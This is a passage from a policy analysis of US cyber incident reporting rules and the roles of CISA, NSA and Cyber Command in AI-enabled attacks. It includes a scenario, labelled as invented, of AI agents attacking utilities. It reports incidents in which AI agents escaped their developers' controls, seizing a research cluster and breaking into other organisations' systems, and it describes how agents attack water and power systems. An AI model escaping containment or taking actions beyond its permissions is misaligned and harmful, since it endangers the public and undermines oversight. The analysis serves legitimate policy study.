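Many speakers wanted CISA to drop the size test because it would cover large companies even if an attack on them posed little danger to essential services. Several also objected that a covered company would have to report attacks on systems that have nothing to do with critical infrastructure, which could overwhelm CISA with reports of little value. CISA did not promise to narrow either definition, but its officials repeatedly asked the speakers for specific wording and objective criteria. Fein and colleagues took this as a sign that CISA might make technical clarifications.

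The worry about too many reports is partly justified, given CISA's vacancies. CISA would have to read every report promptly to find the few that pointed to a spreading attack. Automated tools could help sort the reports, but staff would still have to call the victims.

Duplication is probably the strongest complaint. In 2024 CISA counted more than three dozen federal requirements to report cyber incidents, and every state has a data breach law. A bank must notify its federal regulator of a serious incident within 36 hours. A listed company has four business days to tell investors after deciding an incident is material, and a hospital has up to 60 days to report a large breach of patient records. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* noted that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

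Congress allowed a company to skip the CIRCIA report if it already has to give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time. But the exception applies only if CISA has an agreement with that agency to share the reports, and the 2024 proposal did not identify any existing requirement that would qualify. At the town halls, CISA said it would work with other agencies to avoid undue burden, but it did not agree to revisit what "substantially similar" means.

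In late September Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). How much duplicate reporting companies avoid will depend on how many sharing agreements CISA has signed when the rule takes effect. Without them, a hospital under attack would have to write an extra report even if the definitions matched closely.

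Speakers also complained about the 72-hour deadline, which CISA has little room to change because Congress set it. CISA replied that a company could report what it knew and send the rest later. Others warned that a collection of reports on companies' defences and unrepaired flaws would be a target for hackers. CISA acknowledged the risk and seemed willing to ask for less detail.

### Case 1: an AI agent attacks a utility

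Suppose an AI agent breaks into a privately owned water company that serves 40,000 people and changes its chemical dosing settings. The company is above the 3,300-person threshold, and the incident would probably count as substantial, since CISA's examples include an attack that noticeably raises the chance of a hazardous release during water purification.

If the company's staff realised at 9 a.m. on Monday what had happened, their report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday. CISA would then have until Friday morning to share it with the EPA, the sector agency for water. The company could report sooner, and CISA could warn others as soon as it heard. But if both used the full time allowed, an agent that needed six hours for each target could attack more than a dozen other utilities, one after another, before the EPA saw the first report. Several agents in parallel could attack many more.

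The company might not know that the attack involved AI, and would not need to know in order to report it. Its report would contain what its own machines recorded, but nothing from an AI developer's logs.

Small utilities leave a larger gap in reporting. Most community water systems serve 3,300 people or fewer, and many of these would not have to report incidents. A campaign against them could do a good deal of harm but produce few mandatory reports.

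### Case 2: someone breaks into an AI developer

The proposal's list of covered entities does not name AI developers, but the largest ones would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic are far too big to be small businesses, and they fit best in the information technology sector. If CISA dropped the size test, as industry wants, a developer that sold its models to federal agencies would still qualify as a government supplier. A developer could also qualify by selling software that has direct or privileged access to computing resources, which seems to include a programming agent that runs commands on a customer's machine.

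If hackers copied the weights of an advanced model, the developer would probably have to report it. The proposed definitions do not single out weights, but CISA said that a "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically count as a substantial incident, and weights are among the most valuable data a developer has. The source of the breach would not matter, so an employee who copied the weights without permission could trigger the same duty as a foreign intelligence service.

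Congress also gave CISA a reason to cover developers explicitly. In deciding who must report, CISA has to consider how far a break-in, "including the accessing of sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information or penetration testing tools", would help someone disrupt critical infrastructure. Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A model that can find and exploit thousands of flaws resembles a penetration testing tool, and its developer may also hold a list of unfixed flaws.

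CISA would learn from the report how the thieves got in and roughly what they took. The statute's list of required contents does not include what a stolen model can do, which is what a utility preparing for an attack would most want to know.

### Case 3: an attacker misuses a model and the developer's systems are untouched

Under the proposed rule, Anthropic would probably not have had to report the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, even though it had the most complete account of the campaign. Each breached organisation that qualified as a covered entity would probably have had to report.

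This is because a covered cyber incident is a substantial incident "experienced by a covered entity", and each of the four results concerns that entity's own systems, information or operations. Anthropic's servers worked as designed when they answered a customer's requests. The customer violated the company's terms of use and probably several criminal laws, but did not break into Anthropic's systems.

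CISA could not get around this with a subpoena, because CIRCIA lets it demand information only from an organisation that seems to have suffered a covered incident and failed to report it. The FBI could still seek the records with a warrant, but someone would first have to suspect that the developer had them.

Some kinds of misuse come closer to being reportable. If the attacker used a stolen customer account, the developer arguably suffered unauthorised access, though one stolen account might not be a substantial loss. If the attacker hijacked an AI agent that the victim already used, the victim might have to report the hijacking as a supply chain compromise. The developer would have to report it only if it also substantially harmed the developer's own systems or business.

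Escaped agents can fall into two cases at once. During the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models took administrator control of one of the company's own research clusters. This looks like a substantial loss of control over OpenAI's systems, whatever the cause. The proposal excludes incidents that someone carries out in good faith at the system owner's request. OpenAI could argue that it had ordered the hacking test, but it had not asked the models to take over the cluster. OpenAI might have had to report the takeover of its cluster but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

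Anthropic's escaped agents damaged other organisations' systems but apparently not Anthropic's, so the company would probably have had nothing to report under CIRCIA. Two of the three organisations in its July disclosure had not noticed the intrusions. A victim's 72-hour reporting period starts only when it has reason to believe an incident occurred, so CISA might have received no reports.

The final rule could change the second case more easily than the third. CISA could name AI developers among the covered entities, or list the theft of model weights as an example of a substantial incident. It could also narrow the technology criteria so that fewer developers qualified. Requiring a developer to report attacks on other companies would probably take an act of Congress, because the words "experienced by a covered entity" come from the statute. CISA has also said that it may raise the statute's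 minimum threshold for a reportable incident but may not lower it.

### What California and New York require

Two states have passed laws that require AI developers to report dangerous incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Both laws apply to companies that train the largest models, and most of the obligations fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

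| | CIRCIA, as proposed | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force on December 5, 2026 | No | Yes | No |
| Who receives the report | CISA | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| What triggers it | Serious harm to the company's own systems or operations | Certain deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or deception by a model | Largely the same as California |
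| Largest fine | No set fine for failing to report | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California defines four kinds of reportable event, which it calls "critical safety incidents". The first is the theft or alteration of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, that results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. The third is a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model using deception to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

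The second kind could include misuse, which CIRCIA does not cover. But California defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident would have to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and involve one of a few listed dangers, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The 2025 espionage campaign would not have qualified, because it caused no known injuries or damage on that scale and people approved its main steps.

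The laws differ on the theft of model weights. If hackers copied a model but had not yet hurt anyone with it, the developer would probably have to tell CISA under the proposed federal rule, but would not have to tell California. New York's original bill would have required a report of stolen weights, or of unauthorised use of a model, if the event gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Later amendments brought the bill's definitions close to California's.

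OpenAI's escaped models might fit California's fourth kind of incident because they defeated barriers the company had put around them. But lawyers could dispute whether the models used "deceptive techniques" and whether the hacking test was designed to provoke such behaviour. The case is weaker for Anthropic's models, which reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake.

California may pass incident reports to the federal government but does not have to. The state can also let developers follow a federal reporting standard instead of its own, if it finds the federal one at least as strict. CIRCIA would be a poor substitute because it covers harm to the developer's own systems, while California's law mostly covers harm the model does to people. A developer could therefore have to file both reports, only one or neither.

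Both state laws could also face a legal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

### Reporting voluntarily in the meantime

According to Mascellino, CISA introduced a more detailed form for voluntary reports on November 9, 2026. It asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, an insider or social engineering (tricking people into giving access). It also asks victims to describe the attacker's actions using terms from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking methods. If hundreds of victims use the same terms, CISA can more easily see that their attacks belong to one campaign.

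CISA did not say whether companies would use the same form under CIRCIA. Federal civilian agencies already have to report incidents, and CISA encouraged other organisations that suffer incidents to report them too. The form seems to suit a victim better than a developer that has seen its model attack someone else. However, CIRCIA allows any organisation to volunteer information about a cyber incident and gives that information most of the protections of a required report.

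A developer's lawyers would still have to check what its report could include, because CIRCIA does not permit disclosures that the Stored Communications Act forbids. The developer could describe the methods it had seen and warn of a flaw the attacker was exploiting, but might have to leave out the customer's name and prompts.

The administration is still pushing voluntary reporting while the mandatory rule is pending. In a December 7 memo, the White House told regulatory agencies to review their policies immediately and encourage companies to share more about cyber threats (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). Banks and power companies have regulators that can act on this instruction. No federal agency has the same general responsibility for AI developers, so the memo may have the least effect on the companies that hold the records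 of misuse.

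## When NSA and Cyber Command may act

What NSA and Cyber Command may each do depends largely on who the attacker is and where the computers are, and an AI-enabled attack can obscure both. Neither may take over a private network to stop an attack, and a hospital or water company under attack would not normally call either one.

### One officer, two sets of powers

NSA and Cyber Command are both headquartered at Fort Meade, Maryland, and one officer leads both, an arrangement officials call the "dual hat". Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered the creation of Cyber Command in June 2009, and NSA lent it people and equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). NSA already knew how to operate in foreign networks, so putting its director in charge of the new command avoided building the same skills twice. The first Trump administration raised Cyber Command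 to a full combatant command but kept the shared leader.

General Joshua Rudd has led both NSA and Cyber Command since March 2026. The Senate confirmed him 71 to 29 after Senator Ron Wyden held up the nomination amid Democratic concerns about Rudd's experience and grasp of surveillance limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump NSA, Cyber Command Pick Confirmed by Senate After Holdup* (2026). Newsday (2026) reported that Rudd promised at his January hearing to follow the Constitution and the law when using NSA's surveillance tools.

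Rudd leads both NSA and Cyber Command but has different supervisors in each job. As NSA director, he collects intelligence under the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence, according to his written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*. As head of Cyber Command, he answers to the Secretary of Defense, and an assistant secretary for cyber policy supervises the command.

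The two bodies also work under different laws. An NSA analyst who copies files from a hacker's server is collecting intelligence under surveillance law. A Cyber Command team that wipes the same server is carrying out a military operation and needs military orders, even if it gained access the same way. Rudd cannot use one body's powers to fill a gap in the other's.

### What NSA may collect

NSA does much of its spying abroad under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in December 1981. The order lets NSA collect signals intelligence for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes, generally without court approval. If a Chinese hacking unit controlled its AI agents from a server in Singapore, NSA could break into that server.

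The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before wiretapping someone inside the United States for intelligence purposes. The court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. Since 2008 the government has also needed a court order to target an American abroad.

Section 702 of the act lets the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence direct an American communications company to hand over the messages of a targeted foreigner abroad without an individual warrant. The court approves the rules each year. There were about 268,600 targets in 2023. The section is temporary, and Congress renewed it for two years in April 2024.

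An AI developer might count as one of these companies. The definition includes firms that offer computing services to the public, and in 2024 Congress added others with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. If a developer qualified, NSA could receive a foreign hacker's prompts without the warrant the FBI would usually need. No public court ruling appears to have settled whether AI developers qualify.

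NSA inevitably picks up Americans' information too. For example, a server holding stolen hospital records is a legitimate foreign target, but the records belong to American patients. Rules approved by the Attorney General limit how long NSA may keep such material and who may search it, and reports usually leave out Americans' names. NSA can still give the FBI a victim's identity when the FBI needs it to warn the victim.

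Hackers can exploit the difference between foreign and domestic surveillance. In March 2021 General Paul Nakasone, who then led both NSA and Cyber Command, told senators that foreign hackers were using American servers because NSA had a "blind spot" there. An attack that ran through an American AI service would raise a similar problem. NSA might see an attacker's computer in Shanghai, while the FBI would have to piece together what happened inside the United States.

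Section 702 surveillance did not prevent the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, but officials said in 2023 that it had helped to verify the hacker's identity and recover most of the ransom. This is one of the few cases in which officials have described what such surveillance achieved. The Justice Department announced on June 7, 2021, that it had seized 63.7 bitcoin, then worth about $2.3 million, of the roughly 75 that Colonial paid.

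### What NSA may protect

NSA can require action only on national security systems. In 1990, President George H. W. Bush's National Security Directive 42 made NSA's director the "National Manager" for these systems. In January 2022, President Biden authorized the director to issue binding operational directives, which set standing requirements, and emergency directives to the agencies that own these systems.

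On June 12, 2026, President Trump replaced both presidents' directives with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (White House, 2026). The NSA director remains National Manager and can still issue an emergency directive when a threat is serious. But standing directives now come from the Committee on National Security Systems, whose chair is a member of the National Security Council staff. NSA has one of the committee's four seats. The other three belong to the chief information officers of the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the federal government, while CISA can only recommend an adviser.

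The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the memorandum as empowering NSA's director. The memorandum does so in technical work, since NSA will assess security across these systems and supply the committee's staff, but it takes away a power the director had over standing orders. The committee had 90 days to decide which of NSA's binding directives to adopt as its own, and NSA must then withdraw all of them.

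The memorandum also orders new rules for reporting incidents on national security systems. NSA had 60 days to propose them, the committee had 60 more to adopt them, and agencies had another 60 to update their procedures. If every step took the full 60 days, agencies would finish on December 9, 2026, so some may still have been using their old procedures on December 5.

NSPM-12 covers contractors that run national security systems for an agency, as the National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026) noted. A developer that runs its model on a classified network for the Pentagon could therefore have to follow an emergency directive, which NSA would send to the agency in charge. The memorandum gives NSA no similar control over the service the developer sells to everyone else.

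NSA's help to defence contractors is mostly voluntary and includes free services such as threat intelligence and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious sites. The Pentagon can demand more through its contracts. A standard clause gives contractors 72 hours to report an attack that affects sensitive defence information and requires them to preserve images of the affected machines for at least 90 days. Some AI developers with Pentagon contracts might therefore have to report a break-in to the military even while CIRCIA's rule is pending. The clause would not normally cover a customer's misuse of a developer's model.

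NSA can also protect the public by disclosing software flaws it finds instead of keeping them for spying. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows 10, then installed on about 900 million devices, and Microsoft released a patch on January 14. AI is now finding flaws by the thousand, so NSA will face this choice more often.

The 2026 defence act also requires NSA's director to write guidance to help AI companies defend AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). In September 2026 NSA was planning five new mission centres, with AI, China and cyber among their subjects, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (2026). Work on the change was due to begin in October.

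### What Cyber Command may do abroad

The basic military statute is section 394 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. It requires the Secretary of Defense to prepare for cyber operations and to conduct them "when appropriately authorized", including in response to a foreign power's attack on an American company. The operations can be secret and take place outside of war. Section 394 does not approve any operation, so someone must still give the order.

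The statute also treats secret cyber operations as "traditional military activities". Without that label, some of these operations might count as covert action, which requires a written finding from the president and notice to the intelligence committees. Instead, the Pentagon briefs the defence committees every quarter and must tell them about the most sensitive operations within 48 hours.

Congress added a more specific authority in the 2019 defence act. It applies when the president or the defence secretary determines that Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" in cyberspace against the American government or people. Cyber Command may then take proportional action in foreign cyberspace to disrupt, defeat and deter the attacks. A December 2022 law gives the president a similar authority against any foreign power that attacks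 the government or critical infrastructure.

These provisions fit a long AI-run campaign better than a single devastating strike, which might end before it could qualify as "ongoing". Section 394 could still cover a response to the single strike. But none of these laws makes Cyber Command responsible for attackers inside the United States, and both campaign provisions are limited to foreign cyberspace. If a Chinese operator rented processors in Virginia to run an open-weight model, the FBI or the cloud company would have to shut them down.

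Cyber Command also sends teams abroad to defend allies' networks when the host government invites them. Before Russia's invasion, it sent specialists to Ukraine to strengthen networks and identify hacking tools, according to Demarest (2023), in *Haugh, Biden's pick to lead CYBERCOM and NSA, pushes Ukraine aid*. The mission involved about 40 people and ran from December 2021 to March 2022. Such missions can give the United States an early look at tools that hackers might later use against American targets.

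### Who approves an operation

Under President Obama, a proposed cyberattack could go through a long review by several agencies and often needed the president's approval. National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which President Trump signed in 2018, lets the president delegate authority over operations for a particular mission to the defence secretary. The secretary can then approve them without asking the president or other agencies each time, according to *More Oversight Won't Slow Down America's Fight Against Ransomware* in The National Interest. The article also cited a report that the Biden administration had refined the memorandum.

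NSPM-13 is classified, so its exact limits are not public. A 2019 law requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within 15 days when the president delegates such authority, and again when the secretary approves a plan for using it. The second notice must list the countries where the military may act. The committees would probably learn of a fast operation after it had happened.

Delegating authority in advance may matter more as attacks speed up. A defense secretary who already had authority to act against a known Chinese hacking group could approve an operation against its servers within hours. If the attacker were unknown, the secretary might have no delegated authority, and officials would first have to identify the attacker.

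Cyber Command has acted against criminals as well as states. In September and October 2020 it disrupted TrickBot, a network of at least a million infected computers that Russian-speaking criminals controlled. The command sent the computers false settings that cut them off from their operators, but the operators soon began to recover. In 2023 Congress affirmed that the military could conduct cyber operations against Mexican criminal organisations involved in smuggling and trafficking.

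Even lawful operations need people to carry them out. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian cyber official, said in September 2026 that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Lori Reynolds, a retired Marine general, has warned that the military's approach of constantly engaging hackers abroad assumed there would be few sophisticated adversaries. AI could give many more groups that level of skill.

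Cyber Command is also adopting AI, and 2026 is the first year it has had dedicated funding for this, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Its chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, said it was testing different levels of human oversight but would not release a tool with no human in the loop. Attackers may not follow the same limit.

### The August 2026 memorandum and private contractors

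On August 12, 2026, Trump created another way to conduct cyber operations abroad, which Cyber Command does not run. The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American companies break into, spy on or damage the systems of foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. The programme's two directors, from the Justice Department and Homeland Security, must approve every operation in writing.

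An operation would work roughly like this:

1. A company signs a contract with one of the two departments, which can require it to put up at least $1 million that it would lose for breaking the terms.
2. The company proposes an operation, perhaps using threat information from its customers.
3. Officials check that it would not interfere with work by the military, law enforcement or intelligence agencies.
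4. The directors approve it, unless it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone or to amount to a use of force under international law.
5. The company carries it out under federal supervision, and must stop and report if it finds that it has unintentionally hit an American or a computer in the United States.

The programme excludes foreign governments, but officials must assume that a group does not belong to a foreign government unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This assumption is risky early in an AI-enabled attack, when a state unit and a skilled gang may look much alike. Lukasz Olejnik, an independent security researcher, warned that an operation could damage systems linked to a state and cause a wider conflict (Coker, 2026, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*). Nick Carr, who tracks hackers at Microsoft, said few organisations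 can reliably identify cybercriminals.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) that the memorandum creates no new legal authority. He also pointed out that a company acting for the government loses some of the legal powers it has when protecting itself. So an AI developer might be free to examine a hacker's account to defend its own service, but need a warrant to do the same as a federal contractor.

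Nick Leiserson of the institute doubted that the programme could be both fast and safe. Checking each operation against the government's own operations takes time, but skipping the check could ruin an investigation just before an indictment. Bailey (2026) argued in *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble* that companies able to act at scale are also unlikely to accept poorly defined legal risks.

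The directors had until October 11 to agree on operating procedures. Four days later, payment and protections for companies were still unresolved (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program*). The first report on the programme is due in February 2027. Until contractors have shown they can do the work, the FBI and Cyber Command are more likely than contractors to carry out an urgent operation.

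### Military help at home

Inside the United States, the military normally helps only when a civilian agency asks. If CISA ran out of specialists during a campaign against power companies, it could ask the Pentagon for help. Pentagon officials would consider whether the help was legal, what it would cost and whether it would weaken the military's readiness for other missions. If the defence secretary approved, military specialists would support CISA's work, but they would still generally need a company's consent before entering its network.

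The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 limits what NSA and Cyber Command could do inside the United States by making it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Soldiers could probably help a utility remove malware and restore its controls, but they could not search a suspect's home or seize a computer for the FBI. Examining a victim's servers for evidence is harder to classify, because the same work can both repair a network and build a criminal case. Courts have said little about how the act applies to such work.

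It may also be unclear which military command would take charge. In 2016 the Government Accountability Office found that some Pentagon documents pointed to Northern Command, which handles most military help at home, and others to Cyber Command. Rudd told senators in January 2026 that orders from the president or the defence secretary would set out how the two commands worked together. That allows flexibility, but the president or defence secretary would have to decide in the first hours of a crisis.

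Most well-documented military help with domestic cyberattacks has come from the National Guard, whose members a governor can call up without federal approval. The Posse Comitatus Act does not cover the Guard while it serves under a governor. Officials in St Paul, Minnesota, detected a ransomware attack on July 25, 2025, and the governor activated Guard cyber specialists four days later. About 3,500 city employees had to reset their passwords in person. An attack on many states at once would be harder to handle, since each governor would want to keep their own state's specialists.

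### Four facts that would change their role

NSA and Cyber Command would start in support of the FBI and CISA in most attacks on private companies. Four developments could bring them closer to the centre:

| Development | What they could then do | What they still could not do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign state is behind the attack | NSA can target the state's hackers, and Cyber Command can disrupt their systems abroad if it has orders | Take over a company's network or direct the FBI's investigation |
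| The attack damages military or classified systems | Cyber Command can defend military networks at once, and NSA can issue emergency directives for national security systems | Give orders about civilian agencies' ordinary systems or private networks |
| Armed conflict begins | Cyber Command can use destructive cyberattacks alongside conventional force, within the laws of war | Ignore surveillance law or police the country |
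| The president issues an order | Cyber Command can carry out operations that the defence secretary could not approve alone | Override a statute, such as the Posse Comitatus Act |

The military's operation against the Internet Research Agency is an example of the first. The agency was a Russian company with ties to the Kremlin, and its employees posed as Americans online to influence elections. Cyber Command cut off its internet access on November 6, 2018, the day of the midterm elections and less than three months after the 2019 defence act became law. Officials had already studied the company for years, but they might know little about a new group using AI.

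An attack on the military's own networks led to Cyber Command's creation. In 2008 a worm spread from an infected USB drive into classified and unclassified military systems. The Pentagon took about 14 months to remove it, in an operation called Buckshot Yankee. Because the military was defending its own machines, it did not need a company's consent or a civilian agency's request.

Cyber Command can also support an armed raid. On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in an operation with more than 150 aircraft. Trump attributed power cuts during the raid to a cyberattack, but Otto reports that experts told CyberScoop the physical attacks alone could plausibly explain them. The administration described the raid as support for an arrest, so it was open to dispute whether the raid counted as armed conflict. A formal declaration of war would let the Attorney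 General approve wiretaps without a court order for up to 15 days, but Congress has not declared war since 1942.

A president can order a cyberattack without starting a war. On June 20, 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, Trump called off air strikes that he had been told might kill 150 people. Cyber Command still attacked Iranian military computers that day, with no known deaths.

An escaped AI agent might meet none of these conditions. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, no foreign power was attacking, and the models ran on an American company's computers. Cyber Command would have had no enemy to disrupt abroad, and NSA would have had no obvious foreign target. Either could have lent specialists at a civilian agency's request, but OpenAI, Hugging Face and civilian officials would still have made the important decisions. The president could order more military support,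 but would need some other law to make the company follow orders.

### Whether one person should lead both

Supporters of the shared post argue that Cyber Command depends on NSA's knowledge of foreign networks. A 2022 study for the defence secretary and the Director of National Intelligence concluded that separate leaders would make protecting the country more expensive and less decisive, according to the Congressional Research Service. One leader can also quickly settle a common dispute over whether to disrupt a hacker's server that NSA has secretly entered. Disrupting the server may stop an attack but prevent NSA from seeing what the hackers do next.

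Critics see the same dispute as a reason for two leaders. An NSA director could argue for continued spying and a separate commander for action, and the defence secretary or the president would hear both cases. Each job is also enough to fill one person's time, and NSA's new work testing AI models adds to the load. In 2013 a panel that reviewed surveillance for President Obama recommended splitting the jobs and suggested that a civilian lead NSA. Obama declined at the time but called for a split in December 2016.

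Because NSA and Cyber Command share a leader, one dismissal can also leave both posts vacant. Trump fired General Timothy Haugh in April 2025, and both bodies had only an acting head for almost a year, according to The Record's *Rudd confirmed to head NSA, Cyber Command after near year-long vacancy*. NSA's top deputy lost their job at the same time as Haugh.

The evidence for keeping the arrangement is weaker than it looks. The public knows the 2022 study's conclusion mainly through Haugh, who held both jobs. The officials who commissioned the study also oversaw the two bodies. The Congressional Research Service has suggested that Congress could order an independent study. MeriTalk reported that Rudd called the shared post "a very effective construct" in January but promised to keep reviewing it. DefenseScoop's *Trump's cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he'll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA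 dual-hat* (2026) also covered that pledge, which left Rudd free to recommend a change.

Congress has made it harder to split the leadership of NSA and Cyber Command. The 2026 defence act bars the Pentagon from spending money to "reduce or diminish" the Cyber Command leader's responsibilities, authorities or oversight, which effectively protects the shared post, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. Such bans often last only a year, and fiscal year 2026 ended on September 30. Even if this one has lapsed, an older law would still require senior defence officials to certify that a split would not harm Cyber Command's effectiveness.

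Having one officer lead both NSA and Cyber Command would probably help in an attack that unfolded within hours, because that officer could compare NSA's intelligence with Cyber Command's options without waiting for another agency. The drawback would grow in a longer crisis, because the president would keep hearing from the same person about what the hackers were doing, whether to strike back and how well the strikes had worked.

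## One attack followed through the first thirty days

Nobody has yet reported an AI-run attack that cut off power or water across several states, so this example and its companies, places and numbers are invented. The legal powers are real and current as of December 5, 2026.

People using false names open accounts with a large American AI developer. They use its hosted model to run AI agents that disrupt five power companies and four water utilities in three states. The agents also get into the network of a contractor that makes parts for Navy ships.

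The targets are plausible. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research to that effect in October. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) found that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately planning for the aftermath of a disaster, which they thought would most likely be a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders expected a major event within six to 12 months, though OpenAI said it did not treat its own scenarios as inevitable.

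### The division of labour

If every agency used the powers it already has, they would divide the work roughly like this:

| Agency | Task in this attack | Legal basis | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Investigate, identify and disrupt the attackers | PPD-41 and federal criminal law | Usually needs a warrant for the attackers' prompts |
| CISA | Help utilities remove the agents and warn others | PPD-41 and section 659 of title 6 | Needs each utility's consent and cannot demand the developer's logs |
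| ODNI | Combine what the intelligence agencies know | PPD-41 | Cannot demand a company's records |
| Department of Energy | Work with power companies on restoring supply | Sector role and the Federal Power Act | Emergency orders need a presidential declaration and do not cover local lines |
| EPA | Work with water utilities | Sector role and the Safe Drinking Water Act | Emergency orders require an imminent danger to health that state and local authorities have not dealt with |
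| Pentagon | Find out what the contractor lost | Contract terms | No similar hold over the utilities |
| NSA | Look for the attackers' communications abroad | Executive Order 12333 and surveillance law | Cannot take over a private network |
| Cyber Command | Prepare to disrupt servers abroad | Section 394 of title 10 | Needs an order to act |
| CAISI | Advise on what the model can do | Voluntary agreements with developers | Cannot demand access to a model |
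| National Security Council staff and National Cyber Director | Settle disputes and brief the president | PPD-41 and a 2021 statute | The director may not direct investigations, military operations or intelligence work |

### Hour 1: Monday, 6 a.m.

Staff at a power company lose control of several substations, and 90,000 customers lose electricity. Forty miles away, the monitoring screens at a water utility go blank, so its operators start running the pumps by hand.

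Each company knows only about its own problems. Neither knows that this is an attack, let alone that an AI agent is involved. The contractor has noticed nothing. The developer's monitoring may have flagged a few odd accounts, but an employee reviewing them would have no reason to connect them with a blackout.

The two companies are in charge at this stage, and no one has asked the developer for anything. If the power company believes that a cyberattack has interrupted supply, it must send the Department of Energy an emergency report within an hour. The water utility has no comparable federal duty while CIRCIA's rule is pending, so its manager can choose to call the FBI, CISA, the EPA or no one.

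### Fault or attack?

The manager would probably suspect a fault first, and would usually be right. Whittaker (2026), in *Outages keep piling up. Or are we just noticing them more?*, wrote that people tend to ask early in a big outage whether hackers caused it. Whittaker has covered cybersecurity for more than a decade and says hackers are almost never the cause.

The outages of November 2026 show how hard it can be to tell. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, listed these among others:

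- November 11: Microsoft's email and other workplace services failed worldwide.
- November 13: a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years.
- November 16: a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase.
- November 17: Apple services, Marriott's website and an internal NSA network for classified information all had problems.

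The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or malicious, and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack. But the explanations came slowly and did not always match. Microsoft partly blamed a recent server upgrade, then traced the failure to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. NSA said its network had gone down during routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said more specifically that some systems had failed to restart after staff patched the PHP flaws that AI had helped to find.

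The Associated Press also reported a real attack that month. On November 24, a person familiar with the matter told the news agency that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system. It was unclear who they were or what they had taken. An official used to blaming outages on bad patches could easily have explained a break-in the same way.

AI makes this confusion worse by increasing both attacks and patches. McMillan (2026) reported in *What's Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel* that private incident responders were so busy that they were turning customers away, so a small water utility might struggle to hire anyone to find out what had happened. In the example, the power company's engineers spend most of Monday checking whether a weekend patch caused the failure.

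### Hour 24: Tuesday

By Tuesday morning, six utilities have reported failures, and two of them have found an intruder. The intruder works so fast and steadily that their responders conclude it must be an AI agent, but they cannot tell which model it uses. Hugging Face had the same problem in July. It knew that an AI agent had taken tens of thousands of actions on its systems over a weekend, but not which model the agent used, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

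The FBI opens a full investigation and leads the threat response. CISA leads the asset response, sends teams to the utilities that ask for them and publishes an alert. The utilities can refuse CISA's help and ignore its advice.

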